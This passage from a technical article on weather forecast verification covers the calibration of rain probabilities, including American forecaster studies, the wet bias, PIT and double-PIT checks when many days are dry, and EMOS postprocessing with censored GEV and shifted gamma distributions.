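| ENS | 0.066 | 0.044 | 0.266 | −9% |

The raw ensemble did worse than a constant forecast of the base rate, which would have scored 0.244. In its reliability diagram, it rained on 12.5% of days when 9 to 20 of the 52 members had rain (17 to 38%), and on 48.1% of days when 21 to 42 did (40 to 81%). The ensemble did worse because its forecasts were mostly too wet and because, within each of these wide ranges, rain was no more frequent when the forecast was higher.

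EMOS removed nearly three quarters of the miscalibration but also lost about a third of the discrimination. It scored about the same as the reference forecast, since 92 days are far too few for a difference of 0.002 to be meaningful. The logistic forecast was no better calibrated than EMOS but separated wet days from dry ones much better. Rain in northern tropical Africa is unusually hard for weather models to forecast, so these scores are not typical of other regions.

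### What early checks of American forecasters found

Meteorologists have been checking their probability forecasts for an unusually long time. In their 1984 review, *Probability forecasting in meteorology*, Allan Murphy and Robert Winkler call the field unique in having very large sets of probability forecasts that researchers have evaluated in detail.

Studies by Murphy and Winkler supplied much of the early evidence. Murphy and Winkler (1977), in *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature*, concluded from operational and experimental programmes in the United States that forecasters could use judgement to produce reliable probabilities for both. One plausible reason is that forecasters get practice with quick feedback, since they learn within a day or two whether it rained. In Winkler and Murphy's St Louis experiment, five of the fourteen forecasters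 each prepared more than 100 sets of forecasts in under five months.

These forecasts were also skilful. *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts* (Bickel and Kim, 2008) reports that the National Weather Service forecasts in the 1977 paper improved on the base rate by about 31%, averaged over lead times. In the later sample used in *Diagnostic verification of probability forecasts* (Murphy and Winkler, 1992), the improvement at three successive lead times was 57, 38 and 30% in the cool season and 37, 24 and 21% in the warm season. Summer showers are harder to predict at a point, and every later study of American forecasts described here shows the same seasonal gap.

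### The Weather Channel, 2004–2006

By the 2000s many Americans got their rain probabilities from private companies. Bickel and Kim examined the largest, The Weather Channel, whose forecasts reached more than 87 million households by cable. The company did not archive its forecasts, so Bickel and Kim copied them from its website every day from November 2004 to January 2006. They started with one city in each state and dropped eight where the nearest suitable rain gauge was too far away. They collected about 169,000 forecasts for the remaining 42 cities. Each forecast covered 7 a.m. to 7 p.m., either on the same day or up to nine days ahead.

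Same-day forecasts between 40 and 90% were well calibrated, but the low ones were not. The company forecast a 20% chance for the same day 4,930 times, and it rained on only 5.5% of those occasions. With so many cases, the 99% consistency bar runs only from about 18.5 to 21.5%, so chance cannot explain the gap, even if dependence between the cases makes the true bar several times wider. A constant forecast of 18%, the frequency of rain over all same-day periods, would have scored better on those 4,930 occasions because it is closer to 5.5%.

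Forecasts of 0% and 100% also failed the test. This was almost inevitable, because a single wet day after a forecast of 0% makes forecasts of 0% uncalibrated. Bickel and Kim recommended forecasts in steps of 5%, from 5% to 95%.

The long-range forecasts were overconfident. For nine days ahead, the company issued many forecasts of 0 and 60%, but the observed frequency of rain ranged only from 12 to 32%. Skill relative to the base rate fell from 36% for the same day to 5% for six days ahead and −12% for eight. Skill inevitably falls with lead time, but calibration need not worsen. A forecaster can stay calibrated by moving the probabilities closer to the base rate as the weather becomes less predictable. The break after day six occurred because the company's meteorologists rarely edited forecasts beyond that day, and the website showed the computer's numbers directly.

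The histogram also shows that The Weather Channel almost never forecast 50%, which the points on the diagonal could not show. Of its 16,815 forecasts for eight days ahead, 4,082 were 60% and only 95 were 50%. Bickel, Floehr and Kim (2011), in *Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers*, report that the company avoided 50% on purpose because it believed people would read it as an admission of ignorance. But 50% is a strong forecast in a place where it rains in only about 21% of such periods. Avoiding it made the forecasts worse, because the company had to issue 40% or 60% when it had reason to say something in between.

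### Three providers, 2008–2010

The 2011 study is much larger, covering almost 13 million forecasts for 734 stations across the contiguous United States from November 2008 to October 2010. The forecasts came from the National Weather Service (one to three days ahead), The Weather Channel (one to nine) and CustomWeather (one to fourteen). The table gives the average forecast minus the observed frequency of rain, in percentage points, with the cool season (October to March) before the slash and the warm season after it. A plus sign means the forecasts were too wet.

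| Days ahead | Weather Channel, 2004–06 (whole period) | Weather Channel, 2008–10 | National Weather Service, 2008–10 | CustomWeather, 2008–10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +5.2 | – | – | – |
| 1 | +3.4 | +3.2 / +0.6 | −1.7 / −3.0 | −3.0 / −6.4 |
| 2 | +3.1 | +1.5 / −0.2 | −3.1 / −4.5 | −0.7 / −1.5 |
| 3 | +3.1 | −2.0 / −2.6 | −5.0 / −6.0 | −0.8 / −1.7 |
| 4 | +2.5 | −2.4 / −2.9 | – | −1.7 / −2.0 |
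| 5 | +2.1 | −2.8 / −2.9 | – | −2.2 / −2.2 |
| 6 | +1.9 | −3.4 / −3.1 | – | −2.0 / −2.4 |
| 7 | −1.5 | −5.0 / −4.3 | – | −2.1 / −4.2 |
| 8 | +5.2 | +2.3 / +2.8 | – | −1.4 / −3.9 |
| 9 | +2.1 | +1.6 / +2.2 | – | −1.0 / −4.1 |

The Weather Service's web page did not display a probability of 0 and usually left out 10% too, so Bickel and colleagues counted every blank as 0. Most readers would read a blank that way, but this makes the official forecasts look drier than the forecasters intended. CustomWeather's forecasts covered 24 hours instead of 12, so its base rate was about 31%, compared with 22% for the others.

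Average errors can also hide errors that cancel out, and the diagrams showed several. When The Weather Channel forecast 70% for the next day, it rained 84% of the time, more often than when it forecast 80%. The Weather Service's next-day forecasts between 40 and 80% in the warm season were about five points too low. Bickel and colleagues suspect that this was partly due to rounding to tens, and that a published 40% stood for anything from 40 to 50%. With about 250,000 forecasts per season at each lead time, an error of this size is far outside the bars, but it would change few people's plans. In the Weather Service's Brier scores, the gain from resolution was about ten times the penalty for miscalibration.

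The Weather Service had better skill scores than The Weather Channel, the other provider of 12-hour forecasts. In the cool season, its forecasts improved on the base rate by 47, 41 and 33% at one, two and three days ahead, compared with 42, 37 and 27% for The Weather Channel. Part of the gap could come from timing, since the Weather Service's forecast period began up to three hours earlier in western states and so was slightly easier to forecast. But in the Northeast, where the periods coincided, its skill at one day ahead was still 50%, compared with 44% for The Weather Channel. Bickel and colleagues concluded that The Weather Channel generally added no skill to the free official forecast.

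CustomWeather published probabilities in steps of 1%, and up to six days ahead, rain was usually more frequent after a forecast one point higher. From the seventh day on, its forecasts had almost no resolution and did worse than always forecasting the base rate. Its founder told the researchers that the data for those days contained no usable probabilities, so the company had derived them from predicted rainfall totals.

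These results describe the procedures of three organisations up to 2010, so they cannot show whether it rains on 20% of the occasions when a weather app today gives a 20% chance. Checking that requires a new archive of forecasts as the public saw them, with the matching gauge records.

### The wet bias

Forecasts have a wet bias if their rain probabilities are higher than the observed frequency of rain. The clearest case in these studies is The Weather Channel in 2004–06. Its same-day forecasts were too high by an average of 8.6 percentage points in the warm season and 2.9 in the cool season.

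The usual explanation is that a company gets fewer complaints if it errs towards rain, because people remember an unforecast shower that ruined a picnic but hardly notice carrying an umbrella for nothing. Bickel and Kim offer a more mundane explanation for the low probabilities. The Weather Channel's meteorologists edited the description of the weather, for example from "partly cloudy" to "isolated thunder", rather than the probability itself. Software then changed the underlying numbers just enough to fit the new words. Any probability up to 29% counted as a dry forecast, and the software seems to have treated all such values as nearly the same. This explanation doesn't assume a commercial motive, though it is compatible with one.

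Government forecasts, as well as commercial ones, can be biased towards rain. Wilks analysed 406,856 forecasts of rainfall totals for 6 to 10 days ahead, which the US Climate Prediction Center issued between 2001 and 2012. They gave probabilities for drier, near-normal and wetter conditions, each of which should occur a third of the time. Drier conditions occurred more often than forecast, and near-normal and wetter conditions less often.

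Most people lose more from a soaking than from carrying an umbrella, which is the argument for a deliberate wet bias, but the cost-loss rule already allows for this because people with much to lose act at a low probability. Suppose that for someone carrying an umbrella is 1 unit of bother and getting soaked is 10, so that carrying one is worthwhile when the chance of rain is at least 10%. Over 100 days with a forecast of 20%, this person carries the umbrella every time and bears 100 units of bother. If rain follows only 5.5% of those forecasts, leaving it at home would have meant 55 units. People who would act at a 5% chance carry the umbrella whether the forecast is 5.5% or 20%, and those who act only above 20% leave it at home in both cases, so nobody who follows the rule gains from the inflated forecast.

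Publishing a 20% chance of rain when the calibrated probability is 5.5% could help people who ignore low probabilities that they should act on. Someone who should act on a 4% chance, but who treats anything under 10% as no rain, is better off with the inflated forecast. A forecaster can serve this person just as well by printing "take an umbrella" beside the calibrated probability, without misleading everyone else.

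A constant wet bias would do little harm, because regular users could learn to discount it. The table shows that the bias can change within a few years. Someone who learned in 2005 to lower The Weather Channel's rain probabilities for three to six days ahead would have been making them worse by 2009, when they were already too low.

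## Calibration of rainfall amounts when many days are dry

A rain probability covers one threshold, while a forecast of the rainfall amount gives a probability for every threshold through a distribution function F, where F(y) is the forecast probability that the amount Y will be y or less. If F(0) = 0.60, F(1 mm) = 0.80 and F(5 mm) = 0.95, the chance of a dry day is 60%, the chance of more than 1 mm is 20%, and the chance of more than 5 mm is 5%. F is zero for negative amounts, jumps to 0.60 at zero and then rises smoothly towards 1. This lump of probability at zero makes rainfall forecasts harder to check and to correct.

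### Four kinds of calibration

A whole distribution can agree with the observations in several ways. Four of them matter most for rain:

- Auto-calibration: among the days with the same forecast distribution, the amounts follow that distribution, so P( Y ≤ y | F ) = F(y) for every y.
- Threshold calibration: every exceedance probability is reliable, so P( Y ≤ t | F(t) ) = F(t) for every threshold t. The reliability diagram then follows the diagonal at 0.25 mm, at 10 mm and at any other amount.
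- Probabilistic calibration: the probability integral transform (PIT), which is F evaluated at the observed amount, spreads evenly between 0 and 1.
- Marginal calibration: the average forecast matches the observed frequency, as for a single event but now at every amount, so the mean of F(y) over all days equals P( Y ≤ y ) for every y.

Users would like auto-calibration, because it lets them trust the whole distribution as issued. But it is almost impossible to check, because a method such as EMOS hardly ever issues exactly the same distribution twice, so a group of days with the same forecast usually contains only one day. Forecasters therefore have to check the other three forms of calibration.

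### The PIT and the lump at zero

For temperature, F has no jump. If the forecasts are calibrated, the observation falls below the forecast's 10% point on 10% of days, below its 20% point on 20% of days, and so on. The values of F(Y) are then spread evenly between 0 and 1, so their histogram is flat. A U-shaped histogram means that too many observations fall in the tails, usually because the forecast distributions are too narrow. A sloping histogram suggests bias.

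With rain, this breaks down even for perfect forecasts. On a dry day F(Y) equals the forecast probability of a dry day, and on a wet day it is higher. If a forecaster rightly gives a 60% chance of a dry day every time, 60% of the values are exactly 0.6 and none are lower. The histogram has a gap on the left and a spike at 0.6. Yang (2024), in *Diagnostics for Regression Models with Semicontinuous Outcomes*, proves the general result. If d is the dry probability, which may change from day to day, correct forecasts give

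P( F(Y) ≤ s ) = s × P( d ≤ s ),

whereas a flat histogram would require this to equal s. Suppose that d is 0.2 on half the days and 0.8 on the other half. Only 25% of the values are then 0.5 or lower, instead of 50%.

The usual repair is to randomise the PIT:

Z = F(Y−) + U × ( F(Y) − F(Y−) ).

Here F(Y−) is the value of F just below the observed amount, and U is a random number between 0 and 1. On a wet day F has no jump at the observed amount, so Z is simply F(Y). On a dry day F(Y−) is zero, so Z is a random point between 0 and the forecast probability of a dry day. If the forecasts are right, Z is uniform. For example, if the dry probability is 60%, the dry days are spread evenly between 0 and 0.6 with a density of 1, and the wet days have the same density between 0.6 and 1.

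Yang objects that the random draws add noise, because two analysts with the same forecasts and observations can get different histograms. The noise is considerable in a short record. Suppose 60 of 100 days are dry, the forecast dry probability is always 60%, and the histogram has ten bins. The dry days should put ten values in each of the first six bins, but the random draws alone move each count by about three either way.

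The noise disappears if the analyst spreads each dry day evenly over its range instead of placing it at a random point. With ten bins, a dry day with a 60% dry probability then adds one sixth of a day to each of the first six. The result is the average of infinitely many randomised histograms. *New goodness-of-fit diagnostics for conditional discrete response models* (2017) traces the idea to Handcock and Morris in 1999 and to Czado, Gneiting and Held in 2009, who used it to check calibration. The bins of the averaged histogram vary less by chance than those of a randomised one, so the usual bars for a flat histogram are somewhat too wide for it.

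### Ranks for ensembles

An uncorrected ensemble is a set of separate values, so forecasters check its calibration by ranking the observation among the members. With m members, the rank runs from 1 (below all of them) to m + 1 (above all of them), and every rank is equally likely if the ensemble is calibrated.

Dry days produce ties between the gauge and ensemble members. If k members and the gauge are all dry, Vogel, Knippertz and colleagues (2017), in *Skill of global raw and postprocessed ensemble predictions of rainfall*, draw the gauge's rank at random from 1 to k + 1. Three of the ten members in the invented ensemble above (0, 0, 0, 0.1, 0.4, 0.5, 0.9, 2, 4 and 11 mm) are dry, so a dry gauge gets a random rank from 1 to 4, while a gauge with 1.2 mm gets rank 8. Giving every dry gauge the lowest rank would put too many days in the first bin of the rank histogram and make a good ensemble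 look too wet.

Vogel and colleagues compare ensembles of different sizes with EMOS distributions by converting the observation's rank in an ensemble of m members to a random number between (rank − 1)/(m + 1) and rank/(m + 1). This number, which they call the unified PIT, should be uniformly distributed for both kinds of forecast if they are calibrated. On the Guinea Coast of West Africa, about 56% of observed daily amounts were below all 52 members of the European Centre's ensemble, compared with about 2% expected for a calibrated ensemble of that size.

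Forecasters often summarise ranks as coverage, the share of observations that fall within the ensemble's range. With eight members, an observation can take nine ranks, seven of which lie within the range, so a calibrated ensemble should have a coverage of 77.8%. Baran and Nemoda (2015), in *Censored and shifted gamma distribution based EMOS model*, found 67.8% for an eight-member ensemble over the north-western United States in 2008, which is clearly too low. For an eleven-member Hungarian ensemble they found 84.2%, close to the nominal 83.3%.

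Zeros complicate coverage as well as ranks. When all eight members and the gauge are dry, the observation is within the ensemble range, but a random rank would be the lowest or highest, and so count as outside, two times in nine. Counting all such days as covered therefore gives a calibrated ensemble more than its nominal coverage where dry days are common. If the Hungarian ensemble's 84.2% coverage was counted this way, the ensemble may still have had too little spread.

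### What a wrong dry probability does to the histogram

A PIT histogram mixes errors in the dry probability with errors in the amounts. To separate them, suppose that the forecast distribution of amounts on wet days is exactly right. Let d be the forecast dry probability and g the share of days that are dry. The dry days spread evenly over the stretch from 0 to d, and the wet days over the rest, so the density of the PIT is

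g/d below d, and (1 − g)/(1 − d) above d.

In case (a), the forecast always gives a 60% chance of a dry day, but only 40% of days are dry. The density is 0.4/0.6 = 0.67 up to 0.6, and 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 above it.

In case (b), the forecast alternates between a 20% and an 80% chance of a dry day, but half the days are dry under either forecast. When the forecast is 20%, the density is 2.5 in the first fifth of the range and 0.625 elsewhere. When it is 80%, the density is 2.5 in the last fifth and 0.625 elsewhere. The average of the two densities is 1.56 in the first and last fifths and 0.625 in between.

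| Share of days in each fifth of the PIT range | 0–0.2 | 0.2–0.4 | 0.4–0.6 | 0.6–0.8 | 0.8–1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct forecasts | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| (a) Always 60% dry, 40% of days dry | 13% | 13% | 13% | 30% | 30% |
| (b) 20% or 80% dry, half of days dry | 31% | 12.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% | 31% |

In both cases, the forecast is overconfident about whether it will rain, but its wet-day amounts are correct. An analyst who sees the histogram for case (a) might conclude that the forecast amounts are too small and scale them up. In case (b), the analyst might read the U shape as too little spread and widen the distribution of wet-day amounts. Either change would make the wet-day amounts wrong.

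A reliability diagram for the rain probability shows both faults. In case (a), it has a single point, at a forecast of 40% and an observed frequency of 60%. In case (b), it has points at forecasts of 20% and 80%, both with an observed frequency of 50%. A check of marginal calibration detects the fault in (a) but not in (b), where the average dry probability and the share of dry days are both 50%.

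The amounts can have a check of their own. On wet days only, the quantity

( F(Y) − F(0) ) / ( 1 − F(0) )

is the PIT of the forecast distribution for a day on which it rains. It is uniform in both cases, which clears the amounts of blame.

Yang calls separate checks of zeros and positive amounts naive, partly because many models, including most versions of EMOS, describe both with the same parameters, so an analyst cannot adjust one without changing the other. That makes errors harder to correct, but it still helps to know which part is wrong before choosing a different distribution or adding a predictor. Yang also objects that diagnostics for yes-or-no outcomes have unsolved problems of their own, but this objection is somewhat weaker now that Dimitriadis and colleagues have removed the arbitrary bins from reliability diagrams.

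### Which kind of calibration implies which

If amounts follow F on every set of days with the same F, they also match the forecast probabilities on larger sets that merge several of these. For example, they exceed 5 mm on 30% of all the days with a 30% chance of more than 5 mm. Auto-calibration therefore implies threshold calibration, which in turn implies marginal calibration because we can merge all the days. Auto-calibration also implies a uniform PIT. None of these implications holds in reverse, and a uniform PIT and marginal calibration do not imply each other. In case (b), if wet-day amounts have the same distribution in both groups, the forecasts are marginally calibrated but the PIT is U-shaped, so marginal calibration does not imply a uniform PIT.

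For a yes-or-no event, auto-calibration and threshold calibration are the same because the forecast is a single number. A uniform PIT is also equivalent to them, as the density formula above shows. Forecasts with a dry probability of d produce a step in the PIT histogram at d unless g equals d. Forecasts with other dry probabilities have no step at d, so they cannot cancel it. The histogram is therefore flat only if every forecast is reliable.

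With three possible outcomes, the steps can cancel. *Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation* (Gneiting and Resin, 2022) gives an example with three ordered outcomes, which can stand for a dry day, light rain and heavy rain. The forecaster issues forecasts A, B and C equally often.

| Forecast | Forecast chance of dry / light / heavy | Observed frequency of dry / light / heavy | PIT density in each quarter of the range |
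|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 / 25 / 25% | 50 / 10 / 40% | 1.0, 1.0, 0.4, 1.6 |
| B | 25 / 50 / 25% | 10 / 80 / 10% | 0.4, 1.6, 1.6, 0.4 |
| C | 25 / 25 / 50% | 40 / 10 / 50% | 1.6, 0.4, 1.0, 1.0 |
| Average | 33 / 33 / 33% | 33 / 33 / 33% | 1.0, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0 |

The densities follow from the randomised PIT. After forecast B, for example, light rain gives PIT values between 0.25 and 0.75. Light rain occurs on 80% of those days, so the density in that range is 0.8/0.5 = 1.6.

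The averages match, so the forecasts are marginally calibrated, and the PIT is flat. The reliability diagrams are perfect too. The forecaster gives a 25% chance of a dry day in B and C, and such days are dry 10% and 40% of the time, or 25% on average. The 50% chance in A is right. For heavy rain, the 25% forecasts in A and B are also right on average, and the 50% forecast in C is right. Yet none of the three forecasts is right as a whole. A farmer who wants light rain after sowing would get it 10% of the time when the forecast chance is 25%, and 80% of the time when it is 50%. A reliability diagram for light rain alone, the band between two thresholds, would show this error.

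Gneiting and Resin prove that threshold calibration implies a uniform PIT if the distribution functions rise continuously over the same range and the forecaster uses a finite or countable number of them. Rainfall forecasts break the continuity condition because F jumps at zero. If that is the only jump, the implication still holds, because reliable dry probabilities make the PIT density of the dry days equal to 1, and the original argument covers the rest. It can fail when F also jumps at positive amounts, as it does in forecasts for rainfall categories. In another example by Gneiting and Resin, with the same forecasts A, B and C but different outcomes, the probabilities are reliable at every threshold, yet the PIT density in the four quarters is 1.0, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.0.

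### Double PIT calibration

Yang's alternative to randomising starts from the ordinary F(Y). If the forecasts are correct, the probability that F(Y) is at most s is s × P(d ≤ s), where d is the forecast probability of a dry day, so F(Y) is not uniform. Applying this distribution function to F(Y) gives a uniform value. In practice, the analyst multiplies F(Y) by the share of days in the record whose dry probability is F(Y) or lower. For example, if the dry probabilities in a record are spread evenly from 0 to 1, a dry day with a dry probability of 0.6 gets 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, and a wet day with F(Y) = 0.9 gets 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81.

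Resin and colleagues (2026) turn this into a general definition. Forecasts are double PIT calibrated if F(Y) has the distribution it would have if every outcome were drawn at random from its forecast. They prove that auto-calibration implies double PIT calibration, that double PIT calibration is equivalent to a uniform PIT if F has no jumps, and that it is equivalent to auto-calibration for yes-or-no events. For outcomes that take some single values with positive probability, double PIT calibration neither implies nor follows from threshold, probabilistic or marginal calibration.

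This independence makes it useful as an additional check. In the example with the farmer, F(Y) would be 0.5 or lower on 41.7% of days if the forecasts were right, but it is that low on only 36.7%. The double PIT therefore reveals a fault that does not show up in the flat PIT, the matching averages or the reliability diagrams at any threshold.

It can also miss faults that those checks detect. The next table keeps forecasts A, B and C but changes the outcomes. The first two rows are the examples from Gneiting and Resin, and the last two are from Resin and colleagues.

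| Observed dry / light / heavy (%) after A | After B | After C | Reliable at every threshold | Uniform PIT | Marginally calibrated | Double PIT calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 / 10 / 40 | 10 / 80 / 10 | 40 / 10 / 50 | yes | yes | yes | no |
| 50 / 40 / 10 | 10 / 50 / 40 | 40 / 10 / 50 | yes | no | yes | no |
| 67 / 33 / 0 | 42 / 17 / 42 | 0 / 33 / 67 | no | yes | no | no |
| 0 / 25 / 75 | 25 / 50 / 25 | 25 / 75 / 0 | no | no | no | yes |

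In the last row, forecast A gives a 50% chance of a dry day, but none of the days with this forecast are dry. The double PIT does not detect this error, so it is not a sufficient check of calibration on its own.

The method also requires dry probabilities that differ from day to day, because the second transformation gives a uniform value only if F(Y) varies continuously. If the forecast always gives a 60% chance of a dry day, all the dry days get the same value and the spike remains. This should seldom matter for EMOS probabilities, which vary, but it may matter for raw ensemble counts, which take only a few values. There is little evidence from rainfall. Yang tested the method on simulations and on American health spending, which is also often zero, and the 2026 paper is purely theoretical.

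### Checks to use together

Resin and colleagues recommend combining checks based on different kinds of calibration, and suggest that the PIT and the double PIT may complement each other for discrete outcomes. For rainfall, the sensible first check is the reliability diagram at the lowest threshold, because an error in the dry probability distorts every PIT histogram. The next checks are diagrams at a few higher thresholds that suit the users' needs, and one for a band of amounts if light rain matters to them.

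The PIT histogram then covers the amounts as a whole. It should use the averaged version or several random draws. A second histogram, limited to wet days, shows whether the fault is in the dry probability or in the amounts. Vogel and colleagues used 20 bins and had more than 3,000 cases per season in their smallest region. With 3,000 cases, each bin should hold about 150 days, give or take 12 or more, so a 10% excess in one bin is barely distinguishable from chance.

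Formal tests of uniformity need similar caution. Baran and Nemoda tested the corrected forecasts for the American ensemble on 10,000 random samples of 2,500 cases. The average p-values were 0.154 and 0.310 for two versions of EMOS, and 0.044 for Bayesian model averaging, a method that mixes one distribution per member. If the tested values were exactly uniform, the p-values would average about 0.5, so all three methods probably remained somewhat miscalibrated, although for EMOS the test would not have detected this in a typical sample of 2,500 cases.

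Marginal calibration is the easiest check. It compares the average forecast probability of zero and of each band of amounts with the observed frequencies. *Illustration*, a software tutorial on three-day rainfall totals in Innsbruck, compares an ordinary linear regression with a model censored at zero, which assigns all the probability of negative amounts to dry periods. The linear regression predicted far too few dry periods, slightly too many small totals and too few large ones, whereas the censored model matched the observed frequencies well. This check can reveal a distribution of the wrong shape, but it cannot show whether the forecasts match the rainfall on individual days.

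The double PIT is worth adding when the dry probabilities vary from day to day, since it takes little extra work and can catch errors that cancel out in other checks. Heavy rain needs a separate check, tail calibration, because even the last bin of a PIT histogram consists mostly of days with ordinary rain.

An uninformative forecast of rainfall amounts can pass these checks, just as the constant base-rate forecast of rain can. Vogel and colleagues included a reference forecast based only on past rainfall at the same place and time of year, and its PIT histograms were about as flat as those of EMOS. Choosing between two forecasts that both pass therefore requires a score such as the CRPS.

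## How EMOS turns an ensemble into a rainfall distribution

To build an EMOS forecast, one chooses a type of distribution and the formulas that link its parameters to the ensemble, then estimates the coefficients from past forecasts and observations. For rain, choosing the distribution is the difficult part because many days are dry and rainfall amounts have a long right tail.

### The original form for temperature and pressure

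In 2005 Gneiting, Raftery and colleagues, in *Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting Using Ensemble Model Output Statistics and Minimum CRPS Estimation*, proposed EMOS for surface temperature and sea-level pressure. If X₁, …, Xₘ are the member forecasts and S² is their variance, the forecast is a normal distribution (a bell curve) with

mean a + b₁X₁ + … + bₘXₘ and variance c + dS².

The constant a and the weights b correct the bias and give more useful members more influence. The constant c adds uncertainty that the ensemble lacks, and d determines how much the forecast widens when the members disagree. If the spread of past ensembles did not predict the size of their errors, the estimate of d is close to zero and every forecast has nearly the same width.

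Separate weights make sense only if the forecaster can tell the members apart, for example because each run starts from a different weather centre's data. In many ensembles, the members differ only by random perturbations of the same starting state. These members are interchangeable, so they share one weight, and the mean of the forecast distribution depends only on the ensemble mean.

EMOS can produce a narrower forecast than the raw ensemble, as it did for pressure at Hope Airport, British Columbia, in May 2000. The five members ranged from 1003.7 to 1016.8 millibars. The range of a calibrated five-member ensemble should contain the observation two thirds of the time, and the EMOS interval with the same nominal coverage ran from 1007.3 to 1011.9 millibars. The estimates that day were zero for d and 5.74 for c, so the standard deviation was 2.4 millibars regardless of the ensemble spread.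 Although most ensembles have too little spread on average, EMOS intervals were narrower than the ensemble range in about 28% of the pressure forecasts.

### Why a bell curve fails for rain

Suppose ten members forecast 0, 0, 0, 0, 0.2, 0.5, 1.1, 1.8, 2.4 and 4.0 mm. Their mean is 1.0 mm and their variance is 1.83 mm². A bell curve with this mean and variance puts 23% of its probability below zero and none on exactly zero, although four of the ten members are dry. Because it is symmetric, it also gives a total above 5 mm the same probability as one below −3 mm.

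Left-censoring keeps the convenience of a single curve and removes the negative amounts. Let G be the distribution function of a curve that extends below zero. The forecast distribution is then

F(y) = G(y) for y ≥ 0, and F(y) = 0 for y < 0.

Censoring moves all the probability below zero to exactly zero, so the chance of a dry day is G(0). The chance of any rain is 1 − G(0), and the chance of more than t mm is 1 − G(t) for every threshold t. Truncation, a common choice for wind speed, instead discards the part of the curve below zero and rescales the rest, which would leave no chance of a dry day.

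Because all these probabilities come from one curve, they cannot contradict each other. If a forecaster instead fits a separate regression for each threshold, the regression lines for two thresholds can cross, as Messner, Mayr and colleagues (2013) point out in *Extending Extended Logistic Regression for Ensemble Post-Processing*. The forecast might then give a 20% chance of more than 4 mm and a 22% chance of more than 5 mm, which implies a negative chance of a total between the two.

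A censored bell curve is still a poor model for rain. In the example, it gives a 77% chance of rain, although only 60% of members are wet, and a 0.2% chance of more than 5 mm. Different coefficients could correct the 77%, but the right tail of a bell curve would still fall too fast. EMOS methods for rain therefore censor other curves.

### The censored generalised extreme value distribution

Scheuerer (2013), in *Probabilistic Quantitative Precipitation Forecasting Using Ensemble Model Output Statistics*, censors a generalised extreme value (GEV) distribution. Statisticians mostly use this family for maxima, such as the wettest day of each year, but Scheuerer chose it for its skewed shape and adjustable tail. Its distribution function is

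G(y) = exp( −[1 + ξ(y − μ)/σ]^(−1/ξ) ),

or G(y) = exp( −exp( −(y − μ)/σ ) ) when ξ = 0. The location μ moves the curve, the scale σ widens it, and the shape ξ controls the tail. If ξ is positive, the chance of exceeding a large amount falls off so slowly that very heavy rain remains possible. Scheuerer keeps ξ between −0.278 and 1, where the curve leans to the right and has a finite mean. Before censoring, that mean is

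m = μ + σ(Γ(1 − ξ) − 1)/ξ, or m = μ + 0.5772σ when ξ = 0,

where Γ is the gamma function. For an ensemble f₁, …, f_K, the EMOS equations are

m = α₀ + α₁ × (ensemble mean) + α₂ × (fraction of dry members)

σ = β₀ + β₁ × MD, with MD = (1/K²) Σ |f_j − f_k| over all pairs j, k.

The ensemble mean has the most influence on the forecast. The fraction of dry members helps separate wet days from dry ones, because a mean of 1 mm can come from ten members with light rain or from nine dry members and one with 10 mm. MD, the mean difference between members, measures the spread. Scheuerer prefers it to the standard deviation because MD does not square the differences, so one extreme member distorts it less. Unlike the interquartile range, it responds to every member.

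The first equation sets m rather than μ because, with m fixed, a larger σ spreads the distribution in both directions, which is closer to what greater uncertainty means. If μ were fixed instead, a larger σ would push the whole distribution towards higher amounts.

Scheuerer's starting values for the estimation make a simple example. They are initial guesses, not fitted coefficients: α₀ = 0, α₁ = 1, α₂ = −1, β₀ = 0.1, β₁ = 1 and ξ = 0. For the ten members above, the calculation is:

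1. The ensemble mean is 1.0 mm and the fraction of dry members is 0.4, so m = 1.0 − 0.4 = 0.6.
2. The mean difference is 1.308 mm, so σ = 0.1 + 1.308 = 1.408.
3. The location is μ = 0.6 − 0.5772 × 1.408 = −0.213.
4. The chance of a dry day is G(0) = exp( −exp( −0.213/1.408 ) ) = 0.423, so the PoP is 57.7%.
5. The chance of more than 5 mm is 1 − exp( −exp( −5.213/1.408 ) ) = 2.4%.

The same curve gives a 51.3% chance of at least 0.25 mm, the American threshold for measurable rain. The table compares this forecast with the raw ensemble, the censored bell curve, and a GEV curve that has the same m and σ but a shape of 0.2.

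| Chance of more than | Raw ensemble | Censored bell curve | Censored GEV, ξ = 0 | Censored GEV, ξ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 mm | 60% | 77.0% | 57.7% | 49.5% |
| 1 mm | 40% | 50.0% | 34.5% | 30.8% |
| 3 mm | 10% | 7.0% | 9.7% | 12.1% |
| 5 mm | 0% | 0.2% | 2.4% | 5.3% |
| 10 mm | 0% | 0.0% | 0.07% | 1.0% |

Up to 3 mm, the GEV curve with ξ = 0 stays close to the raw counts, because the starting values make almost no correction. Above 4 mm, where the ensemble has no members, the distribution family and its shape parameter determine the probabilities. Changing ξ from 0 to 0.2 raises the chance of more than 10 mm about fourteenfold. The right value can't be identified from a single ensemble, so ξ has to be estimated from many past forecasts, and all forecasts from one fit share the same value.

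The model has six coefficients, including ξ. Giving each member its own weight would suit an ensemble whose members differ in skill, but it adds many coefficients. For the 20-member German ensemble that Scheuerer used, the larger version of the model, described below, would have had 26 coefficients instead of 7.

### The censored, shifted gamma distribution

A gamma distribution is another right-skewed curve. Its shape k and scale θ follow from its mean μ and standard deviation σ:

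k = μ²/σ² and θ = σ²/μ.

A gamma variable is never negative, so censoring it at zero would change nothing. The remedy is to move the curve to the left by a shift δ and then censor it. If G is the gamma distribution function, the forecast is

F(y) = G(y + δ) for y ≥ 0, and F(y) = 0 for y < 0.

The chance of a dry day is G(δ), the probability that the gamma variable is no larger than the shift.

Suppose that μ and σ are both 3 mm and δ is 1 mm. Then k = 1 and θ = 3, so the gamma distribution is exponential, and the chance of exceeding x mm is e^(−x/3). The PoP is e^(−1/3) = 71.7%. A total of more than 5 mm requires the gamma variable to exceed 6 mm, which has a probability of e^(−2) = 13.5%.

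Doubling the variance while keeping the mean and the shift lowers the PoP to 56.4% and raises the chance of more than 5 mm to 15.7%. Scheuerer and Hamill defend both effects in *Statistical Postprocessing of Ensemble Precipitation Forecasts by Fitting Censored, Shifted Gamma Distributions* (2015). When a forecaster expects about 1 mm but is very unsure, both a dry day and a much wetter one become more likely.

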